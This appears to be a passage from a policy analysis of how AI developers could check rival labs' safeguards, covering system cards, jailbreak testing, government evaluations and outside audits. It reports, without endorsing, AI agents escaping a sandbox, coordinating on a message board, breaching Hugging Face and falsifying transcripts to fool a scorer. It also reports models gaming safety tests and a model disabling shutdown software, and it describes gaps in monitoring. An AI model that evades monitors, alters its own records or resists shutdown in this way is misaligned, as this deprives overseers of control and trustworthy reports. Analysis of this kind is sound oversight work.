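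Other figures seem closer to what a competitor needs but still don't show how well the safeguards work. OpenAI writes that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. The new safeguards would block 90% of such activity if the old ones blocked 9%, but only 10% if the old ones blocked 1%. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work on many different requests. That figure measures the effort put into the search, not how easily an attacker would find a jailbreak.

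A competitor can learn more about which measures exist. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model, while Anthropic's system automatically switches to a weaker model after some biology questions. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive biology and cyber capabilities for trusted defenders. Anthropic releases its model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, and it did so again with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). A competitor therefore couldn't reasonably claim that either company has no filters or access limits.

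A card can also reveal safeguards that a user would never notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes a passage in which Anthropic explains that it has limited Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. A competitor that only tested the model might have concluded that it was bad at this work.

These descriptions can go out of date quickly. Anthropic revised its account of that safeguard two days after publishing the card. In August, it announced a change that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, so the change did not necessarily make the model more dangerous, but anyone relying on the June card would have been wrong about how the filter behaved.

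OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after releasing the model. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that finding no failures in them does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A competitor that read the card on release day could easily have given those tests too much weight.

### From what is written to what is in place

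Even an up-to-date document may describe protections that the developer hasn't put in place. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic addresses this by promising either to keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. This helps with checking Anthropic's record, but a competitor might learn of a lapse only months after relying on the description.

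Some documents are accurate but too vague to compare. In its preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI described layered safeguards "with exact configurations varying across models", which may well be sensible, since a weaker model needs less protection. A competitor that wanted to stay "more protective" than OpenAI, the standard OpenAI's clause sets for OpenAI itself, would have to know the configuration for the model in question.

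Developers also leave out details on purpose, and Anthropic has the clearest published rules for this. It may redact a Risk Report for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from the public, and protecting people's privacy. It promises to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, though often only at a "very high-level". A competitor will therefore know that a passage is missing, but not whether it describes a strong or weak safeguard.

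Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Its CEO, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. If that report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must obtain an external review. For models below that threshold, it can publish a significantly redacted report without external review unless the Trust asks for one.

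At least 200 employees will see the full text and can object if they think the public version is misleading. Outside reviewers would see nearly everything and publish their opinion of the redactions. A competitor would see only that opinion and the public text.

Redaction does the most damage when it hides how a company protects its model weights, because a competitor cannot lawfully test that protection. But companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret, since those details would help thieves.

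### The monitoring gap in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later disclosed which safeguards had actually been in place, so the incident is an unusually good test of how much published documents reveal about a company's safeguards. The most important missing safeguard was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble.

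A competitor trying to assess OpenAI's internal controls in early July would have started with the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on 28 May. In it, OpenAI wrote that its "environments are continuously monitored" and that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) with outgoing connections restricted by default.

The competitor could also have read an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published on 26 June. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared its model's bad behaviour, and listed "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" among the company's good practices. It also warned that a normal pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade such monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

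The GPT-5.6 system card of 9 July would also have given a rival a long account of the safeguards on the finished product, covering training, real-time filters, action against abusive accounts, restricted access and security controls. But Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face without most of these protections, because OpenAI had switched them off to measure what its models could do.

The events inside the company looked very different, according to the incident report by OpenAI:

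- By 26 May, two days before OpenAI published its framework, agents had used a flaw in a package service called Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at around that time.
- On 26 June, the day of METR's evaluation, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cyber evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that stopping the run was not required.
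- On 8 July, the day before the system card came out, agents regained access to the internet after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

In its later investigation, METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated on such a board.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. Eight days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Constantin reported the explanation of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

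A competitor would probably have concluded beforehand that OpenAI isolated its tests and monitored its models closely. Both beliefs were partly right. OpenAI used sandboxes, ordinary security monitoring raised alerts, and chain-of-thought monitors covered many of OpenAI's large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. But a competitor could not have learned from the framework that a cyber evaluation with the usual safeguards switched off could run without any monitoring of the agents' reasoning.

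OpenAI applies the framework's processes to models it has released but only "in some cases" to internal ones, a limit that a very careful reader would have noticed. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore tell from the documents how closely it was monitoring this model.

More detail on the monitors' accuracy would not have helped, because OpenAI's monitors didn't cover the run in which the agents breached Hugging Face. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its current monitoring, if applied to that run, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This result may somewhat overstate the monitoring's performance, since OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

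OpenAI's later accounts also differ in emphasis. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, while in the incident report it wrote that the focus had been on internal coding "rather than research workloads". Both can be true, but a competitor would struggle to work out what share of OpenAI's research had been monitored.

OpenAI's documents probably made its internal controls look stronger than they were, whereas secrecy tends to make a rival's safeguards look weaker than they are. Overestimating a rival's safeguards is the less harmful mistake under a clause like OpenAI's, but in this case it could still have made other developers and regulators complacent about a serious danger.

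The August disclosures were much better evidence, about as strong as a competitor could get, because OpenAI itself admitted that a safeguard was missing. By then, however, the company already required monitoring for all training and evaluations that used tools and involved models at least as capable as Sol. Because OpenAI was already fixing the weakness, the disclosures could not have justified looser safeguards at a competitor from then on.

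### What a score for a framework measures

Some researchers score these documents, which seems to offer a ready-made comparison of developers. For the SaferAI evaluation, Stelling and colleagues gave each of the twelve developers a score between 0% and 100% on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for partial coverage, and 75% or more for thorough coverage. Firm promises score higher than vague ones. One researcher did the initial scoring for most criteria and another for those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

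Risk treatment is the part of the evaluation closest to this question. It covers security, safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and how developers check that these measures work. Anthropic scored 41%, OpenAI 38%, Google DeepMind 27% and xAI 5%. A developer that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54% overall.

Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks and assessed whether a commitment was present, not whether the process behind it was any good, so their scores don't show that OpenAI's models are better protected than Google's. They point out that a company with strong but undocumented protections could score below one with weak protections and a better-written policy. A company could also score well and not keep its promises. OpenAI had the second-highest overall score, at 33%, but no one could have learned about its unmonitored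 evaluations from that score.

The rankings also depend on which evidence researchers include. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the SaferAI study. In AI Lab Watch, a project that covers a wider range of safety practices, Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower focus, since Meta made more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring after release.

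The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, most recently published in summer 2026, also draws on wider evidence. A panel of experts gives companies letter grades, and the edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss used 33 indicators in six areas. This breadth makes the grade more informative about a company as a whole but less useful for a competitor-adjustment clause, because a company can improve its grade through good research or governance while one of its models remains poorly protected. Under section 4.3, OpenAI would have to compare safeguards for a particular capability, which a company-wide average doesn't show.

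Scores are more useful for deciding where to look. A very low score for risk treatment is a good reason to ask a company how it protects its models. It also shows which promises the company has not made and so can't be held to.

### What the law makes developers disclose

False claims about safeguards now carry legal risks, which should make published documents somewhat more trustworthy. In principle, California's SB 53 covers even safeguards that users never see, because it requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model.

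SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general enforces these rules, but the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer.

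The law lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic's own rules are similar. The law preserves evidence for the state but gives competitors no right to see it.

New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Developers that fail to report or make false statements can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

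In the European Union, developers that follow the Code of Practice give their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to deal with the risks. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the document it prepared under the Code. The regulator can therefore know much more than a competitor. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in response to a formal request.

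These penalties make an outright lie less likely, but they may also encourage vagueness. A developer that publishes the exact share of its internal runs that it monitors risks a violation if the figure is wrong. A general sentence about continuous monitoring is much safer, since almost any level of monitoring could make it true. The law may therefore make documents more honest but not much easier to compare.

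Europe's incident-reporting rules may miss some important models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

### The EU Code's standard for knowing another model

Unlike OpenAI's clause, the EU Code describes what a developer must know about another model before relying on it. Under the Code, developers can do less work on a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. OpenAI, for example, plans to skip some updates to its reports when a model passes this test.

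To use a model as a reference, a developer must have sufficient visibility into its characteristics, including its safety mitigations, architecture, capabilities and propensities (how it tends to behave). The Code presumes that developers have this visibility into their own models. Published documents would rarely provide it for a rival's closed model. A system card may describe the capabilities and some of the safeguards, but developers usually keep the architecture secret, and the Hugging Face incident shows how much a reader can miss about internal controls.

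The Code doesn't define "sufficient" precisely, so it leaves room for judgement, as "rigorously confirm" does in OpenAI's clause. But it does list what a developer has to examine. A developer that applied the same list to a competitor-adjustment clause would have to show what it knew about the rival's capabilities and safeguards, and couldn't rely on a general impression that the rival was careless.

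A developer cites another model under the Code because that model is safe, and under OpenAI's clause because it is dangerous. Showing that a model is dangerous can take less knowledge than showing that it is safe. If a rival's public model readily gives working instructions for a biological weapon, a competitor can see that its safeguards have failed without knowing its architecture. But to show that a rival lacks a safeguard that no user would encounter, a competitor would need at least as much visibility as the Code requires, or an admission like the one OpenAI made in August.

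## What testing a rival's model reveals about its safeguards

Anyone with an account can test a rival's model by sending it a dangerous request. The tester chooses the questions and sees how the product responds that day, so the result doesn't depend on what the rival chose to publish. But testing is much better at showing that a safeguard is weak than that it is strong, and many safeguards never affect what a tester sees.

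### How outsiders measure safeguards

The simplest measure of a model's safeguards is the share of harmful requests it refuses, but that share depends heavily on which requests are chosen. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates this. It covers a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws but weren't framed as openly malicious, and it refused none of them. A competitor could cite either result as evidence about Z.ai's cyber safeguards.

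An answer may also be useless to an attacker. CAISI therefore measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, and found that jailbreaks often reduced the amount. Its biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model that gave confident but wrong instructions would look poorly protected.

Refusal rates can also understate how often persistent attackers succeed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that attackers using specially designed inputs still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance of success. A test with one attempt per request would then find that the model blocks about 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who tries ten times gets through about half the time.

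Testers can instead measure how long experts need to get past the protections. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads its team of simulated attackers, reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

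That matches the roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations in the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the report itself, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, limits the gains to the models with the strongest safeguards and to certain categories of malicious request. A competitor therefore can't apply one company's number of hours to another company or to another kind of harm. It can't infer safeguards from capability either, because in the correlation Davies reports, capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

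The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model doesn't measure how long later attackers will need. If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and then posts it online, the next attacker may need only minutes, as long as the developer hasn't blocked it.

None of these measures gives the share of attackers that a rival's safeguards stop, which a developer needs to work out how much its own safeguards still matter. If every attacker is as skilled as the testers and nine in ten give up within an hour, a model that takes seven hours to break stops at least 90% of them. If most attackers would persist for weeks, most would break the same model. Testers can time themselves, but they know much less about how skilled and persistent attackers are.

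### Why weakness is easier to show than strength

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, all 100 would still fail about 5% of the time, so the testers can't confidently rule out a weakness of that size. An attacker who made 100 attempts against such a model would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Attackers may also know methods that the testers didn't try.

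A single successful attack, by contrast, proves that a safeguard can fail. This asymmetry seems to help in applying OpenAI's clause, which depends on showing that a rival's safeguards fall short. It does not help with Anthropic's commitment to match competitors with strong safety measures, because failed attacks are poor evidence that every competitor has contained the risk.

But getting past a rival's safeguard doesn't prove that it is worse than OpenAI's. UK AISI found a way past the protections of every system it tested. It also got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If any bypass counted, OpenAI and its rivals could all cite one another's failures. To confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, someone would have to attack both products with similar effort and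 find a large difference.

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is hard to dismiss as noise, though it doesn't show that the other two models' safeguards can't be broken.

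The test results also rank the companies differently than their frameworks might suggest. Google DeepMind's framework scored far above xAI's for risk treatment in the SaferAI evaluation, yet FAR.AI could break the safeguards on a model from either company for a few hundred dollars.

Even a fair comparison of this kind covers only part of a company's protection:

- **Account monitoring.** A tester who gets a dangerous answer in the afternoon may not learn whether the company would have closed the account the next morning. OpenAI counts such monitoring in favour of its own releases, so it can't ignore a rival's.
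- **Trusted access.** An ordinary account shows what the public can get. It doesn't show how carefully the company chooses the customers who can get more.
- **Weight security and internal controls.** No request to the model tests either of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. This is the closest that two leading rivals have come to the investigation OpenAI's clause calls for, but the companies designed the exercise to study how the models tend to behave. OpenAI (2025), in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, says that both companies relaxed "some model-external safeguards" that would have interfered with the tests, but doesn't list them. The results therefore mostly concern built-in safeguards, and a weak result can't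 show that the finished product lacked a filter. OpenAI's tests also didn't evaluate the full ASL-3 protections around Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API and compared them with four of its own models. In the main jailbreak test, it took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in roughly 20 ways, and had an automated grader score the answers. The main score covered only the most harmful tenth of the results because an attacker needs only one success.

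On the raw scores, the Claude models were slightly less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read through many of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors caused most of the difference. The grader tended to recognise blunt refusals but misread polite redirections as compliance, and Claude redirected more often. A competitor looking for an excuse to relax its own safeguards could have cited the raw scores alone. Other errors favoured Claude, which sometimes seemed to resist an attack only because it hadn't understood the question.

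For some of its other tests, OpenAI took conversations that had fooled its own models and replayed them to Claude. These tests can miss weaknesses that only Claude has. OpenAI also warns that differences in access, and its deep familiarity with its own models, make a fair, exact comparison difficult.

In its half of the exercise, Anthropic found larger differences, though mostly between OpenAI's own models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic could not have drawn the same conclusion about the safeguards on all of OpenAI's models, even those on sale at the same time.

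### Government tests with safeguards on and off

Government institutes publish many comparisons of rival models, but several of them measure capability rather than safeguards. In capability tests, testers often switch off the filters around a model so that refusals don't lower its score. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable US models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the US models, which are active in the public versions, so the results don't show that the US products are more useful to attackers.

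| Test | Protections during the test | Result for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Those built into DeepSeek's weights | With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Not the subject of the test | None; it covered capability and censorship |
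| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Not the subject of the test | None; it covered capability and cost |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 (safeguard tests) | GLM-5.2 without added filters; closed US models as the public gets them | GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Kimi K3's own safeguards; US models without outside ones | Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

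The 94% figure is good evidence about the model that people could download, but weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own service. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally and did not use the company's API, so the results do not reflect any filters on DeepSeek's servers. CAISI warns in its GLM-5.2 assessment that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API might give different results, especially for safeguards.

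CAISI is also not a neutral party. The US government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and when it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary presented them as proof that "American AI dominates". Bias is less of a concern in its GLM-5.2 assessment, because that includes results that favour the model, such as better resistance to jailbreaks than other Chinese models.

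### Why downloadable models are the easier case

Tests of refusals hardly matter for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs a copy can remove most of its protections. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. A competitor can show that most of the safeguards are missing simply by confirming that the weights can be downloaded.

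Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is one partial exception. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this protects an open model more robustly than trying to make the finished model unlearn the material. If done well, the safeguard would remain in copies of the model. Testers would see it as a lack of ability, so they would need a capability test to find it.

In other cases, OpenAI would still have to establish how capable a rival's model is. Government tests that don't measure safeguards help with this, because they give a reason to distrust a rival's own figures. According to DeepSeek, V4 Pro was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, some of which weren't public, it was level with a model released eight months earlier. A developer that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have overestimated both the danger and the case for relaxing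 its own safeguards.

Kimi K3 is harder to judge. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders. On a test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the most capable US models did so 20 times on average. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks, but OpenAI would have to use its own thresholds to decide whether the model was dangerous enough for its clause to apply.

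Evidence about a downloaded model also stays valid longer. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, although the latest model could still disable software meant to shut it down. The improvement does not change the copies of earlier versions that people already have.

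### Grok 4 and OpenAI's trigger

xAI released Grok 4, a closed model, on 9 July 2025, less than three months after OpenAI published its clause. Within days, an anonymous tester wrote on the forum LessWrong that the model had no meaningful guardrails and would answer requests about weapons. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing it without any account of its safety testing. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. On 20 August it published a model card, which described filters on requests about biological and chemical weapons.

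OpenAI could easily have confirmed that xAI had released Grok 4, but confirming that the model had High capability in biology would have been harder. OpenAI first treated one of its own models as High in biology on 17 July, eight days after Grok 4 came out, and did so as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues record that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind strengthened their protections that year because they could not rule out that their models might help someone make biological weapons.

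When a developer is unsure whether its own model's capability is High, treating it as High leads to more protection, but doing the same for a rival's model would help justify less protection. OpenAI would therefore need positive evidence that Grok 4 was High. It could have gathered some by running its own biology tests on Grok 4. If the model refused as rarely as the anonymous tester reported, its weak safeguards would have made this testing easier, because its scores would have been fairly close to its real ability.

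OpenAI also had to show that Grok 4 lacked comparable safeguards. The anonymous report was a good reason to investigate, but one person's results are not rigorous confirmation, and the missing model card did not prove that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI could have produced much better evidence itself by sending the same requests to Grok 4 and its own product from several ordinary accounts, repeating them over several days, and having experts check the answers.

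Such tests could probably have confirmed that Grok 4's refusals and filters were weaker than OpenAI's in mid-July. They could not have shown whether xAI watched for abusive accounts or how well it protected the weights. The results would also have gone out of date quickly. The August model card was published too late to show which filters were running on release day, but once it was out, OpenAI would have had to test again before citing xAI's lack of protection.

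The public evidence in July 2025 therefore did not meet the clause's standard, and OpenAI is not known to have tried to use the clause. The FAR.AI result for Grok 4.5 a year later comes closer to the standard, because the testers attacked one of OpenAI's own models under the same conditions. The clause would still require OpenAI to separate that result by field.

### Access, updates and models that suspect a test

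A rival decides who may use its closed model and on what terms. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic depended on special access, and Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked that access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. A company that wanted evidence for a competitor-adjustment clause would be asking the rival to help build a case against itself. If the company tested without permission, it might break the rival's terms and lose its accounts before finishing the tests.

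Testing can also lead a rival to fix what the test found. UK AISI gives its results to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. This is good for safety, but a published result may describe a weakness that no longer exists, especially if publication is delayed. According to a former US State Department official in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, by contrast, came out seven days after the model. OpenAI's clause would require repeated tests in any case, because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival for as long as it relies on the clause.

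A model may behave differently during a test than in real use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models had become more likely to distinguish the two, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

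This could bias a comparison of safeguards in either direction. A model that treats a prompt as a possible test may refuse more readily than it would for a real attacker, and so look better protected than it is. It may also treat the scenario as fictional, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro did in one of the tests Chow describes, and comply because nothing seems to be at stake. The second error is more dangerous under OpenAI's clause, because it makes a rival's safeguards look weaker than they are. Filters that run separately from the model are less likely to have this problem.

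Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, if the developer lets them see that reasoning. This may become harder, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. The researchers could see the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. A competitor with an ordinary account can expect to see no more than this government institute did, so it may not be able to tell whether a model refused because of its safeguards or because it recognised the test.

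## Confirmation by outside assessors, governments and agreements between developers

Most of the safeguards that documents and outside tests don't reveal are internal, such as how a company guards its weights and which of its own runs it monitors. A rival could learn about them from an outside assessor, a government or the company itself. Technical evidence that a safeguard is running might eventually make some inspections unnecessary.

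| Route | Who sees the safeguards | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor with inside access | A few outside researchers, on terms the developer agrees to | A public report without the confidential details |
| Government | Officials and government testers | Whatever the government publishes |
| Direct exchange | The rival's own staff | What the developer is willing to share and competition law allows |
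| Technical proof | Possibly nobody | That certain software ran on certain machines |

### What METR could see at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board with over 70,000 messages and files. The three also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

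The original plan was for a single two-day visit. On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board, and the researchers then substantially revised their report. An assessor who sees only the evidence a company has selected may not know what is missing. In this case, the correction depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide more.

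Anyone who tries to confirm safeguards by reading a company's records may be reading altered ones. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, so they looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had replaced a command it appeared to run with a different one. All the cases METR found were small trials and easy to spot. But the agents gained administrator access to the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied it, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some entries had been changed.

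A rival would have learned much less about OpenAI's safeguards than about its agents. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, on topics such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. The report comes closest to the subject in a footnote, which says that the cyber filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though the researchers did not test this.

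They also depended on OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They warn that its analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents under review, and that they might not have noticed if it had been deliberately misleading. They could not query the internal model behind most of the attack.

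OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a high-level account of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting decisions.

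Some critics concluded that nobody should call such a report independent, and wanted its investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as air crash investigators. This is a reasonable standard for a serious incident, but more freedom to publish would not have helped a competitor much here, because the seven questions did not cover the safeguards.

The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Rivals would still learn of a weakness only after it had led to harm or a near miss.

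### Reviews before anything goes wrong

Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports require reviewers to know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

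A reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic can withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer comments on the redactions, on whether the report contains enough information and on whether its reasoning is sound. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

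On paper, that is more freedom to publish than METR had at OpenAI, but reviewers get less evidence to examine. Anthropic promises them the report and expects to spend "some time" answering their questions. It doesn't promise them logs, access to its systems or interviews with staff they choose. A reviewer could spot a flaw in an argument about weight protection but not discover that one of the controls it relies on had been switched off. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but it expressly excludes substantive outcomes from that check.

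These reviews would help least with arguments about rivals. If Anthropic justified a release by pointing to competitors' weak safeguards, the reviewer could judge its reasoning but would know only what the report contained about those competitors. A reviewer who had also worked for one of them would normally have to keep confidential what they had learned there. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

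A competitor also needs to know how far to trust a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues, defines an audit as verification by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information, and sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. These range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous verification of the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. METR's investigation was not an audit, but it would fall towards the lower end of this scale because its visits were short and it relied on data that OpenAI supplied.

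Suppose one developer in five lacks a safeguard it claims to have. An audit detects 80% of these gaps and wrongly reports a gap at 5% of the developers that have the safeguard. If the audit finds no gap, the probability that a developer has the safeguard rises from 80% to 95%. For five competitors whose chances are independent, the probability that all of them have it rises from 33% to 77% if they all pass. This large increase matters for Anthropic's commitment to match competitors with strong safety measures, because the commitment depends on whether all of them have such measures.

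The same audit is less useful for OpenAI's clause. If the auditor reports a gap, there is only an 80% chance that it is real, which is hard to call rigorous confirmation. The auditor would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% to raise that to 95%. OpenAI could make its standard of proof much clearer by stating the level of assurance it would accept.

Voluntary audits are better at confirming strong safeguards than at exposing weak ones, the reverse of outside tests. A developer with good protections has a reason to invite an auditor and publish the result, while a careless one can decline. Refusing an audit does not prove that a company is careless, since it may want to protect its trade secrets. Voluntary audits are therefore more likely to stop OpenAI from misjudging a careful rival than to identify a reckless one.

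### What governments can see and what they can pass on

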